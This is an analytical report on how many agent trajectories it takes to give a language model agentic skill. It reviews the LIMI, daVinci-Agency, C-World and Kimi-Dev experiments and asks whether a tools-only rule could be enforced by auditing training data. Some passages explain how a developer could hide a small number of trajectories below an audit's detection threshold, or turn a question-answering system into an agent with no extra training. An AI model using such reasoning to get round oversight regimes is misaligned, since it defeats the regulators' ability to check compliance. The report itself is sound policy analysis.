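# How Little Agent-Trajectory Data Is Enough to Give a Language Model Agentic Skill

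## What agent trajectories are and what a tools-only rule would forbid

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, computes how likely each possible next word is. By repeating this, it can write an answer, an essay or a program. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, a web browser or a command line, in a loop. The model picks an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again until the task is finished. Developers teach models to work this way largely by training them on agent trajectories. An agent trajectory is the full record of a model's attempt at a task: its reasoning, its tool calls and what the environment returned.

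Some researchers and campaigners want to keep AI that answers questions but not build AI that acts on its own across many kinds of task. The simplest version of this is a tools-only rule, which permits AI systems that answer or compute on request and forbids building autonomous general agents. An inspector cannot easily tell which kind a model is from its billions of internal numbers, so one way to check compliance is to audit the training data for trajectories. How well this works depends on how many trajectories it takes to turn a language model into a working agent. In published experiments, that number has ranged from none to tens of thousands.

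### One trajectory, step by step

In an invented example of a trajectory, a user asks a model with access to a shop's code to find out why the checkout page adds sales tax twice, and to fix it. The model reasons in writing that the total probably comes from one function, so it should search the code for "tax". It then issues a tool call, in this case a search command in a fixed format that the surrounding software can execute. The software runs the search and returns two matches, one in the file that handles the cart and one in the file that prints invoices. The model reasons that both files add tax to the same sum, deletes the line in the invoice file and runs the shop's tests. One test fails because the invoice now shows no tax. The model restores the line, deletes the one in the cart file, reruns the tests, which pass, and reports to the user.

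An ordinary question-and-answer example on the same subject would contain a question, such as why a checkout page might add tax twice, and a paragraph naming the likely causes, with no feedback from the environment between them. The trajectory contains many small links between a result and the action that followed it, including a mistaken step and the recovery from it. A developer hopes to teach the model these links. Agentic skill is the ability to finish a multi-step task by choosing actions, reading their results and adjusting. Researchers measure it by success on agent benchmarks.

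The two examples also differ in their number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that models process. The paragraph might have a few hundred tokens, while a trajectory can have from a few thousand to more than a hundred thousand, because it includes every file the model opens and every log it reads.

The web has many forum threads that resemble agent trajectories. A programmer may post an error, get a suggestion, try it and come back with a new error. The thread has the same back-and-forth as the tax example, but with people in both roles. It is not an agent trajectory because no model attempted the task, though a model that learns from it may still pick up some of the same habit.

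### Where trajectories enter training

The longest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Few developers seek out agent trajectories for pretraining, but some trajectories get in because people post their agents' logs online.

Mid-training is a large training stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning that uses data chosen for a field such as software. The data might be code, bug reports and the changes that fixed the bugs. A developer can also mix in trajectories, which may be a small share of the billions of tokens.

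Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further to imitate example outputs. Most deliberate use of trajectories happens at this stage. A developer collects successful attempts, often by having a stronger model do the tasks, and trains the new model to reproduce the reasoning and tool calls. The tools' outputs usually stay in the record as context, but the model is not trained to predict them, because developers don't want it to make up search results.

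In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own trajectories. The developer supplies tasks and an automatic way of scoring attempts, the model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of the actions that led to good scores. An inspector who asks for the training data on the first day of such a run will find tasks and scoring programs but no trajectories, although by the end the model may have learned from more trajectories than any fine-tuning set contains.

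The starting model is the model before the developer adds agent trajectories. It may have only been pretrained or have already gone through every stage above.

### SWE-bench Verified and the resolve rate

The most common benchmark in this literature is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, the model gets the bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to produce a change to the code. The grader then runs tests that the model has not seen. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. The resolve rate is the percentage of issues that the model fixes.

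A resolve rate measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes results back, and the same model can score quite differently in another scaffold. The sample of 500 issues is also modest. The standard error of a rate near 50% is a little over two percentage points, so a gap of that size between two models is weak evidence that one is better. Finally, the benchmark covers software repair, whereas a tools-only rule is about general agents, and a model can be good at repairing Python code but bad at booking a flight.

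### What the proposals ask for

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, the most developed design for a powerful AI that is not an agent. Its world model generates theories that would explain the observed data, and its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. The system keeps no memory between queries and has no goals of its own.

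Their argument relies on three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they worry about, so removing any one would eliminate most of the risk of losing control. Scientist AI is designed to lack goal-directedness, and its affordances are narrow because it can only output probabilities. The paper proposes a research programme and does not call for a ban. It accepts that narrow agents such as self-driving cars may be safe enough to operate, and it offers Scientist AI as a guardrail that could block harmful actions by other people's agents.

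*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) comes closer to proposing legislation. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to stop short of that combination and encourage Tool AI, which may be strong in one or two of the three. He proposes capping training at 10^27 arithmetic operations and running speed at 10^20 operations per second. Developers of systems below these caps that have all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning no one would have to prove fault, and would need a safety and security plan approved before training.

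A developer could escape the strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or "passive". Under Aguirre's definition, a passive system must be very limited in its ability to act or carry out complex multi-step tasks without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". A model that answers questions today would fail that test if an afternoon of fine-tuning, or just a better scaffold, could turn it into a competent agent.

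ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a different limit. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than his own, with categorical prohibitions and a single international body through which all frontier development would pass. He endorses it but expects it to need more political will. The group's founder still had the same target in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026).

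None of the three texts proposes the tools-only rule in its bare form. Bengio and colleagues would build the tool and hope that others prefer it, Aguirre would place heavy legal burdens on general autonomous systems and forbid the largest, and ControlAI would forbid superintelligence whether or not it looked like an agent. The bare rule is a simplification that keeps what the first two proposals have in common, and it raises the question about trajectory data most clearly.

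### Why tools tend to become agents

The idea of Tool AI is older than language models. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, described it in the early 2010s using the example of Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it. An agent would calculate the route and then drive it. Karnofsky found this similarity encouraging, because in most software a programmer can separate the calculating from the executing and leave out the executing.

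Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* draws the opposite lesson, partly on economic grounds. People usually want a task done rather than advice about it, and a human who approves each step becomes the slowest part of the process. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. Competitors who remove the human will win business, and the pressure to do so grows as the AI improves.

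The essay's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what to look at, which data to learn from and which experiments to run will learn more from the same resources than one that learns from whatever dataset it is given. The essay's best example is AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then went from professional strength to superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, because an agent can always decline to act and behave as a tool.

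The argument from intelligence is the weaker of the two here. Many of its examples concern choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image a network should attend to or how long it should keep computing, and a tools-only rule would not forbid those. The proof shows what an ideal agent could match, and the essay concedes that the extra flexibility is harder to build and can need far more computation. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically despite the advantages of agency. Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by staying with tools, and strict liability is meant to change the prices on which the economic argument depends.

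That economic argument still holds up fairly well, so a developer with a permitted model will have a continuing commercial reason to make it autonomous. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Enforcement would therefore have to work against people who would profit from breaking the rule and may be able to do so easily.

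### What the texts contain about training data

The Scientist AI paper treats training data only as a design choice. The system would learn from a fixed dataset with no feedback from the outside world, and narrow systems might learn from a limited one. In the long run, Bengio and colleagues want to train from scratch, because a model pretrained to imitate people could already embody human-like agency. That concern extends well beyond agent trajectories. They note that a language model trained only on human text has no goals of its own, and that developers normally add goal-directedness through instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses) and reinforcement learning. But a user can write a goal into the prompt of the untuned model, and it will produce what a person with that goal would plausibly write next. Scientist AI has the same weakness. A user could repeatedly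 ask it what an agent would do, carry out the answers with ordinary software and feed the results back in, which would create an agent with no additional training.

Branwen's essay makes a similar observation about GPT-3, an early large language model that could imitate agents well even though it was trained only to predict text.

Only Aguirre's proposal includes a provision that a data auditor could use. Among the functions that secure AI chips might offer, he lists "attested training", a cryptographic proof that a particular set of code, data and computing went into a model. An auditor could use this proof to confirm that a dataset is the one the developer used, but would still need to know what to look for in it. Aguirre does not propose inspecting the data. He presents it as an advantage of his scheme that oversight could work from usage reports alone, with no direct access to data or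 models. ControlAI's summary of its plan does not mention training data. Auditing for trajectories would therefore be an addition to these proposals, and the case for it depends on the experimental evidence.

### When a rule on training data binds

A rule binds if a developer who uses enough forbidden data to gain the forbidden skill would probably be caught. Whether it binds therefore depends on both how much data the developer needs and how much the audit can detect. Suppose an audit reliably notices 10,000 trajectories in a dataset but usually misses 500. The audit works if a model needs 50,000 trajectories to become a competent agent. If 300 are enough, a developer can use that many and probably go undetected, so the rule catches only developers who carelessly use more than they need.

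The developer needs the sufficient amount, meaning the smallest number of trajectories that brings a given starting model to a stated level of agentic skill. The number that brings one model to a resolve rate of 20% is a poor guide to how many it needs to reach 50%, or how many a weaker model needs to reach either rate. When an experiment reports a strikingly small number, such as LIMI's 78 trajectories, the starting model is the first thing to check.

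Researchers state the amount of trajectory data as a number of trajectories, a number of tokens, or a share of the training set, and the same data can look orders of magnitude larger or smaller depending on the measure. In a hypothetical fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, 500 are trajectories averaging 20,000 tokens and the rest are short questions and answers averaging about 900. Trajectories make up 0.5% of the examples but about 10% of the tokens, or 10 million out of roughly 100 million. In a pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens, the same 10 million would be one part in a million. A developer can use the number of trajectories to estimate the work of collecting them, and the token total to estimate how much training they represent. An auditor can use the share to estimate how hard they will be to find.

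The rule depends on the threshold share, which is the sufficient amount divided by the size of the data under audit, with both in the same unit. An audit must be able to detect a share this small for the rule to bind. The developer can shrink the share by adding harmless data without making the agent worse, at least up to a point. An auditor who can inspect the fine-tuning set separately from the pretraining set has a much easier job than one who gets all the data combined.

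The question of how much trajectory data is enough raises another, which is whether the trajectories elicit a skill the model already has or confer one it lacks. An experimenter can partly distinguish the two by testing the starting model in a good scaffold before fine-tuning, or by fine-tuning several different starting models on the same trajectories. If one model improves greatly after a few dozen examples and another barely improves, most of the first model's skill came from something other than those examples.

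If trajectories confer the skill, a developer who lacks them cannot build the agent, and an auditor has a sizeable amount of data to look for. If they only elicit it, the rule permits a model that already has the skill, the quantity needed may be tiny, and other methods such as prompting may work instead. Such a model would also have difficulty meeting Aguirre's test for a passive system, because only a modest modification makes it an agent. In the limiting case, no trajectories are needed, so the threshold share is zero and no audit for trajectories, however sensitive, can make the rule constrain developers.

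## LIMI: 78 trajectories and a model already trained to act

The idea that a few dozen trajectories can make an agent grew out of earlier work on fine-tuning with very little data. The 2023 paper LIMA reported that 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses were enough to make a pretrained language model follow instructions well. It argued that pretraining had already supplied nearly all of the model's knowledge and abilities, so the examples only had to elicit them by teaching the model how to respond to a user.

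GAIR, a Chinese research group, applied the idea to mathematics. Its *LIMO* (2025) is a model fine-tuned on 817 examples of mathematical reasoning. It scored 44.6 on the 2025 AIME, a hard American competition for school students, and GAIR called this competitive with models trained on about 800,000 examples. Pengfei Liu is an author of both papers and of *LIMI*, which followed.

In the third paper, *LIMI* (September 2025), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a strong open model on 78 agent trajectories and reported a very large gain. They concluded that machine autonomy comes from careful selection of demonstrations and "not from data abundance". If that holds for language models in general, auditing for trajectories is close to hopeless.

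### How the group made the trajectories

Each of the 78 trajectories began with a request, and Xiao and colleagues collected 60 of these from the work of developers and researchers. Many of the research requests came from the group's own published papers. The other 18 were based on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The group gathered 1,000 pull requests from each of 100 popular projects and sampled 100 per project. It kept only changes of under 1,200 tokens that did more than edit documentation. GPT-5 wrote a request to match each change, and four PhD students checked the match. Several thousand requests remained, and the group picked the 18 that best fitted its two fields, software development and research.

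Four PhD students then worked through all 78 requests with GPT-5 in SII CLI, a command-line environment that members of the group had built. GPT-5 did the reasoning and called the tools, while the students gave feedback and clarified what they wanted. They continued until every request had a successful trajectory. The trajectories average 42,400 tokens and the longest has 152,000, so the set totals about 3.3 million tokens. They show a model working with a person who corrects it, which is quite different from the unsupervised agent that a tools-only rule is meant to prevent.

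The group used supervised fine-tuning on these trajectories to train LIMI from GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, and LIMI-Air from the smaller GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion.

### The scores on AgencyBench

The main test was AgencyBench, which the same group had built. The version used for LIMI has ten tasks, each split into three to eight subtasks, for a total of 49. Four tasks are programming projects, such as a browser version of the board game Gomoku that must eventually include a strong computer opponent. The other six are research jobs, such as analysing the answers of two language models or identifying a basketball player from a long list of clues. The headline score averages three measures: the share of requirements the model meets in its first response, the share of requests it completes within three rounds, and how many rounds it has left when it succeeds.

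LIMI, the fine-tuned GLM-4.5, averaged 73.5, up from 45.1 before fine-tuning. The share of requirements met at the first attempt nearly doubled, from 37.8% to 71.7%. Fine-tuning also raised GLM-4.5-Air's average from 17.0 to 34.3. Xiao and colleagues tested three other open models without fine-tuning, which scored 27.5 (Qwen3-235B), 24.1 (Kimi-K2-Instruct) and 11.9 (DeepSeek-V3.1). GLM-4.5 was already well ahead of comparable models on this benchmark before it was trained on the 78 trajectories.

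### What GLM-4.5 could already do

This lead exists because the developers of GLM-4.5 built it for agentic work. The title of their technical report puts "agentic" first among its three aims. Xiao and colleagues give its success rate at calling tools as 90.6%. They also list it among the models whose training relies mostly on large-scale data synthesis and heavy computation, which they contrast with their own method. That earlier training almost certainly included far more than 78 agent trajectories, so the total behind LIMI's score is unknown but much larger than the 78 the group added at the end.

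GAIR also trained weaker starting models on the same 78 trajectories. Its *LIMI* model card gives AgencyBench results for three Qwen3 models, all much smaller than GLM-4.5.

| Starting model | Before | After the 78 trajectories | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 45.1 | 73.5 | 28.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 17.0 | 34.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 20.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.3 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
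| Qwen3-4B | 4.6 | 8.6 | 4.0 |

The Qwen3 models did well in relative terms, and Qwen3-32B more than doubled its score. But the final model's capability is what matters for a rule against agents, and Qwen3-32B finished at less than half of GLM-4.5's starting score. The 8-billion-parameter model still failed at nearly everything. These uneven gains suggest that the 78 trajectories mostly elicited a skill GLM-4.5 already had.

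The comparison is flawed because the weaker models are also smaller, and a small model may be unable to learn the skill from any number of examples. Separating the effect of size from that of earlier training would require holding size fixed and varying the training, as the Kimi-Dev experiments did. Even so, GLM-4.5 needed at most 78 trajectories to score 73.5 on this benchmark, while Qwen3-8B would need far more, if any number would be enough.

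### Ten tasks in a familiar environment

The score of 73.5 is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only ten tasks and Xiao and colleagues report no error bars. If the tasks count equally, one task going from complete failure to complete success adds ten points, so the whole gain for GLM-4.5 equals about three such changes.

The training requests and the test also share subject matter. One of the group's papers used as a source of research requests introduced DynToM, a dataset about how people's mental states change over time, and another dealt with finding datasets that fit a description. Task 5 of AgencyBench has the model compare language models on DynToM, and task 7 has it find datasets that fit a description. More awkwardly, the LIMI paper illustrates a user request with the Gomoku project, which is task 3 of the benchmark, and the caption presents it as an example of the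 dense learning signals in good demonstrations. The figure may just be a convenient illustration, and Xiao and colleagues do not state that any benchmark task was in the training set. GAIR has published the trajectories, so readers can check whether one was.

The environment probably matters more. The group ran the benchmark in SII CLI, where it had also collected the training data. Fine-tuning on those trajectories gives a model practice with the tools it will have in the test, the format for calling them and the way their results come back. A model that has never seen SII CLI has to work these out during the test.

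*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) expands the benchmark to 138 tasks in 32 scenarios. On ten of the scenarios, Li and colleagues also tested models while changing only the scaffold. GLM-4.6, the successor to GLM-4.5, scored 33.6 in their own scaffold and 44.2 in the one Anthropic publishes for building agents. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's own model, rose from 50.8 to 71.3 with the same change. Kimi-K2-Thinking did best in the group's scaffold, at 50.5, and dropped to 37.7 in OpenAI's. Changing the scaffold can thus move a model's score by ten or twenty points without any training. Li and colleagues did not test LIMI, so its score on the larger benchmark is unknown.

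Xiao and colleagues also tested LIMI without SII CLI on other benchmarks, which cover data science, short programming problems, scientific code and customer service. LIMI averaged 50.0 across the seven scores, against 48.7 for GLM-4.5. The customer service tasks are the most agentic in the set. They come from tau2-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated customer while using the booking or order system of an airline or a shop. LIMI scored higher than GLM-4.5 on the airline tasks (40.0 against 32.0) but lower on the retail tasks (49.1 against 52.6).

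The paper interprets its results as showing that the 78 trajectories improved the model in general and that SII CLI lets the improvement show. It cites LIMI's average of 57.2 with SII CLI and 50.0 without it, but only the first average includes the AgencyBench scores. The 57.2 is also hard to reproduce, since the calculation that gives GLM-4.5's published average gives 54.0 for LIMI. On the seven scores common to both settings, LIMI averages 45.6 with SII CLI and 49.7 without, while GLM-4.5 averages 42.1 and 48.7.

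So the environment made both models worse on these benchmarks, and it hurt GLM-4.5 more. The difference was clearest on the retail tasks, where GLM-4.5 lost almost 16 points with SII CLI and LIMI lost 3.5. This is the pattern to expect if much of what the model learned from the 78 trajectories was how to use one unfamiliar piece of software. That is useful to a developer who has settled on a scaffold, but learning a new set of tools is a much smaller gain than learning to act as an agent.

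The smaller models follow the same pattern. According to GAIR's model card, the three Qwen3 models gained 0.6, 0.8 and 1.9 points on benchmarks other than AgencyBench.

### The comparison with larger datasets

The "less is more" claim also relies on a comparison with three published sets of agentic training data. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on each set and tested each version on AgencyBench. The model scored 29.2 after training on 260 examples from CC-Bench, 36.7 after 7,610 examples of web use, and 47.8 after 10,000 examples of coding. LIMI scored 73.5, which is 25.7 points higher than the model trained on coding examples. The paper's abstract correctly reports this as a relative improvement of 53.7%, but one passage in the results wrongly calls it 53.7 percentage points.

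Two of the three datasets left GLM-4.5 below its original score of 45.1, so they are weak baselines. The three also differ from LIMI's data in size and in almost everything else. For example, other models produced the CC-Bench trajectories in a different scaffold, Claude Code. LIMI's dataset was the only one of the four that the group collected in the test environment.

Dataset size explains little of this. CC-Bench has only about three times as many examples as LIMI, yet the model trained on it scored 44.3 points lower. On the seven scores from other benchmarks, again with SII CLI, the CC-Bench model averages 43.5 and the LIMI model 45.6. Since the gap shrinks to about 2 points on those benchmarks, it mostly reflects how well the training data matches the test.

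LIMI also counts examples when it describes its data as 128 times smaller than the coding set. Its trajectories are unusually long, so the ratio in tokens is probably much lower. If the coding examples averaged 5,000 tokens, for instance, the ratio would be about 15.

A fairer test of whether less is more would vary the number of trajectories within one dataset. The group had several thousand synthetic requests of the same kind and could have trained on 20, 78 and 500 trajectories, but the paper has no such runs. Its results therefore don't show whether 500 would have beaten 78, or whether 20 would have done as well. Where researchers have varied the quantity, using small models, they found that adding demonstrations helped more than selecting them well.

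### Evidence since LIMI

*daVinci-Agency* (2026), a later paper from the same group, repeated the approach with a better starting model, GLM-4.6. The group fine-tuned it on 239 trajectories averaging 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls. Each trajectory follows a chain of up to five linked pull requests, so the model has to build on its own earlier changes. The average of six scores rose from 44.1 to 47.5. The resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.8% to 63.2%, a gain of 12 issues out of 500, which is not much more than the standard error. The largest relative improvement among the agentic benchmarks was on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks across many applications, where the score rose from 15.7% to 23.1%.

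The paper's first figure shows the model scoring more than 148% higher than one trained on 66,000 examples. That percentage matches only the Toolathlon scores, and training on the larger dataset had lowered GLM-4.6's score on that benchmark from 15.7% to 9.3%. The comparison does not include LIMI's 78 trajectories.

GLM-4.6 wrote the 239 trajectories. The group gave it the chained tasks, also used it to grade the results against human developers' code, and kept only the attempts that scored high. The model could hardly have learned an entirely new skill from these examples, since it had already managed to do everything in them. Fine-tuning made its better behaviour more common. The paper treats this as a strength, because the gains did not come from copying a superior model, and describes them as unlocking potential that the model already had. The three Qwen3 models gained between 0.4 and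 1.2 points on average from the same data.

The follow-up also shows that training on more trajectories does not always help. When the group trained GLM-4.6 on 2,786 trajectories built from single pull requests, the model's resolve rate fell from 60.8% to 16.6%. When the group used 600 trajectories that chained pull requests by date, whether or not they depended on one another, the average of the six scores fell slightly below the original model's. A developer who wanted to hide a few hundred trajectories would have the most trouble finding out which ones work, because that takes many trial runs.

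All of these results come from the people who proposed the method. The Hugging Face discussion thread for *LIMI* contains no attempt to repeat the experiment. The data and model weights are public, so anyone with the hardware to train a model of that size could repeat it. Running LIMI and GLM-4.5 in a scaffold new to both, on a benchmark from another group, would be more informative than another set of scores on AgencyBench.

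A separate group at the University of California San Diego made a similar claim in *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The C-World system generates practice environments from 5,571 tools in 204 common applications, such as email and calendars. The researchers used it to produce 1,170 training samples and fine-tune two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. They compared the results with those from two larger datasets, Toucan (119,000 samples) and ToolACE (11,300).

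On BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 19.9% to 28.6%, and Qwen3-8B from 18.3% to 30.1%. The models trained on the larger datasets scored between 27.1% and 29.5%. On MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools and requires several rounds of action per task, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.4% to 15.3%. Training on Toucan's 119,000 samples gave the same result to within 0.02 points. Qwen3-8B reached only 8.9%.

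C-World is a better test than LIMI of whether a little data can teach a skill, because its starting models were weak. The models improved, and cutting the data a hundredfold did not lower their scores on these two benchmarks. But the skill is narrow and performance is still low, since the better of the two models fails about five out of six tasks on MCP-Universe. Xi and colleagues call the samples trajectories in their abstract, although each contains only the first round of a task, in which the model searches for a suitable tool and calls it.

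An auditor would also find it hard to object to such samples, because a single well-formed tool call looks much like the data developers use to teach an ordinary assistant to look up the weather. A tools-only rule would presumably allow that data.

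## Kimi-Dev: the same trajectories given to four starting models

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, varied a model's earlier training while holding its size fixed, which GAIR's tests of LIMI did not do. They took one 72-billion-parameter model at four points in its training and fine-tuned each version on the same agent trajectories, in amounts from none to 5,016. Between those points the model had mostly practised answering single questions about code, such as which file contains a bug. They found that this practice greatly reduced the number of trajectories the model needed to become a competent agent. The ICLR machine learning conference accepted *Kimi-Dev* for 2026.

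The result matters for a tools-only rule because such a rule is meant to allow models that answer single questions about code.

### A pipeline and an agent

Developers have two main ways of getting a language model to fix a software issue. One is a pipeline, in which ordinary software divides the job into fixed steps and prompts the model at each one. Yang and colleagues build on the pipeline from *Agentless* (2024). It first gives the model the issue and an outline of the project, and prompts it to identify suspicious files. Further prompts narrow the search to particular classes, functions or lines. The software then gives the model the code at those places and prompts it for several candidate patches. It also prompts the model for tests that reproduce the bug, runs the patches against those tests and the project's existing ones, and submits the patch that ranks highest.

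The model never decides what to do next. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which uses a similar pipeline, describes the method as not requiring the model to plan sequences of actions or operate external tools. This description nearly defines what a tools-only rule would permit.

The other way is to let the model work as an agent, with a command line and a file editor. Yang and colleagues used a scaffold called SWE-Agent, whose prompt lists five suggested stages: read the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the code, rerun the script, and think about unusual cases. The model may repeat or return to earlier stages, and it stops when it judges the task complete or reaches the limit of 100 turns.

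A bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, shows the difference. A user noticed that symbol objects had gained an internal dictionary they should not have, and guessed that some parent class had lost a declaration. Yang and colleagues ran their pipeline on this issue 40 times, and the model picked the wrong file every time, usually the one that defines symbols.

Four agents, one built from each version of the model, also got their first fix wrong. But each had written a script to reproduce the bug, and rerunning it showed that the dictionary was still there. Three of the agents then switched between files without finding the cause. The agent built from the fully trained version printed all the parent classes, saw that one lacked the declaration, and fixed that class.

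### Training the model for the pipeline

Yang and colleagues started with the pretrained-only version of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it in three stages.

The first was mid-training on about 150 billion tokens, mostly from GitHub pull requests. In the largest part, each change is turned into question-and-answer examples for the pipeline's tasks. The model is given an issue and an outline and lists the files to edit, or is given the files and writes the edit. The group left out every project that appears in SWE-bench Verified. It also compared mid-training on 50, 100 and 150 billion tokens, and the model fixed more bugs with each increase.

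Kimi-Dev next used supervised fine-tuning to train its model to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had located files and written edits and tests for a collection of software issues. From these examples, Kimi-Dev's model learned to analyse a problem at length, sketch several solutions and check its own work.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on code editing only, because the model was already good at finding files. A patch received a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests for that issue and 0 otherwise. A test the model wrote received 1 if it failed on the buggy code and passed once the correct fix was in place. The model got no credit for format or intermediate steps. As training went on, its answers became longer, with more analysis and self-correction.

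In the pipeline, the finished model resolves 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it writes 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue and the software picks the patch that does best on the tests. With one patch and one test, it resolves 48.0%.

### Fine-tuning the four versions

The four versions are the base model, the mid-trained model, the reasoning-tuned model (also trained on the DeepSeek-R1 examples) and the final model (also trained with reinforcement learning). Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each of them on SWE-smith, a public set of trajectories that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced in the SWE-Agent scaffold on synthetic software tasks. They shuffled the 5,016 trajectories and took nested subsets, so every larger set includes the 100 trajectories in the smallest. They ran all tests in SWE-Agent, and also tested each version without this fine-tuning and after a single gradient step, which is one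 small adjustment to the model's internal numbers.

| Trajectories | Token budget | What the group reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The reasoning-tuned model does better than the final model; the mid-trained model trails both |
| One gradient step | 2.1 million | The mid-trained model still trails both |
| 100 | 8.4 million | The final model matches the best score the base model reaches at any size |
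| 200 | 16.8 million | The mid-trained model has caught up with the final model; the reasoning-tuned model drops sharply |
| 500, 1,000 and 2,000 | 37, 74 and 148 million | The final model generally leads |
| 5,016 | 403 million | The base model reaches its best score; the final model resolves 48.6% |

The main result is in the row for 100 trajectories. The base model needs 1.5 × 2^28 tokens to reach its best score. The final model reaches the same score with 2^23, which is 48 times fewer tokens and about 50 times fewer trajectories.

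Yang and colleagues plot the scores for each size as curves, but they give counts in a separate analysis of the models trained on all 5,016 trajectories. Over three runs through the 500 issues, the agent built from the base model succeeded in 578 of 1,500 attempts (38.5%), and the agent built from the final model succeeded in 718 (47.9%). The second figure is close to the 48.6% they report for a single run of the final model, so the first is probably a fair estimate of the base model's best score. By that estimate, 100 trajectories brought the final model to a resolve rate in the high thirties.

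The nine-point gap between the two agents is too large to be noise. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which also gives two models identical fine-tuning data, reports that one of its models varies by about one point between runs on SWE-bench Verified.

The ratio of 48 is less certain. Kimi-Dev tested only a few dataset sizes, so the final model may need fewer than 100 trajectories to match the base model, and the base model might have kept improving with more than 5,016. Where a learning curve is nearly flat, a point or two of noise in the score also corresponds to a large difference in data.

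The token figures work out at 74,000 to 84,000 tokens per trajectory, although the group capped training examples at 64,000 tokens. The figures probably include padding or repeated passes, in which case they measure training effort and overestimate the amount of text. An auditor should rely on the number of trajectories instead.

Among models of the same size, the sufficient number of trajectories varied greatly with earlier training. To reach a resolve rate of about 38%, the final model needed at most 100 trajectories and the base model about 5,000. To reach 48.6%, the final model needed at most 5,016, and the base model did not get there with any number tested. Model size made less difference. SWE-agent-LM, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same data, resolves 40.2%, slightly more than the estimate for the 72-billion-parameter base model.

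These scores were modest even when the paper came out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generated the trajectories, resolved 62.3% in the same scaffold. Developers who want the best possible agent use far more data. For example, the fine-tuning set in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* has about 430,000 trajectories.

### Most of the gain is better bug fixing

Yang and colleagues also looked at where the extra successes came from. They used Kimi K2, another Moonshot model, to label every turn of every attempt with one of the five stages. They could then find the point where an agent had finished its first fix but had not yet rerun its script, and check whether the fix would have passed if submitted then.

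At that point, the agent built from the base model had 484 correct fixes and the agent built from the final model had 605. By the end, the base agent had gained another 94 and the final agent another 113. The final agent therefore finished 140 fixes ahead, and 121 of that lead came before it had received any test results.

The agents also differed, though by less, in how well they used feedback. The base agent turned 94 of its 1,016 failing first fixes into successes (9%), while the final agent turned 113 of 895 (13%). Yang and colleagues call this part of the analysis coarse because the gain after the first fix also depends on how good a test the agent wrote.

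Pipeline training thus improved the model mainly at writing fixes, the skill it targeted, and less at choosing actions and adjusting to results. On this reading, 100 trajectories were enough for the final model because it could already fix bugs and only had to learn to do so through SWE-Agent's tools. The base model also had to get better at fixing bugs from the same trajectories, and 100 were far too few for that.

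Some of what transferred does look agentic. When the group limited the number of turns, the base agent gained little beyond about 50 turns, the mid-trained agent beyond about 60, and the reasoning-tuned agent beyond about 70. The final agent was still improving beyond 70. Yang and colleagues suggest that long written reasoning teaches a model to catch its own mistakes, a habit that carries over to long interactions. This is plausible, though a model that writes better fixes might also use extra turns better for other reasons.

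### The exceptions

Without any fine-tuning, the reasoning-tuned model beat the final model, although the final model had more training. Yang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning fitted the final model too closely to the pipeline's format, in which a model gives one complete answer to one long prompt. In SWE-Agent, a model instead issues a short command and waits for the result.

Later work shows how much format can matter. In *Orchard* (2026), software agents resolved 53.5% to 57.9% of issues in the scaffold they were trained in, and 19.0% to 28.0% in a different one. *Orchard* concludes that the agents had not learned software skills independent of the scaffold.

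If a mismatch between training and test scaffolds can lower a trained agent's score by 25 points or more, removing that mismatch could account for much of the final model's improvement after its first few trajectories. Like LIMI, the Kimi-Dev agents had the advantage of being tested in the scaffold that produced their training trajectories, which for them was SWE-Agent. The experiment does not show how well the model would do in another scaffold after the same 100 trajectories.

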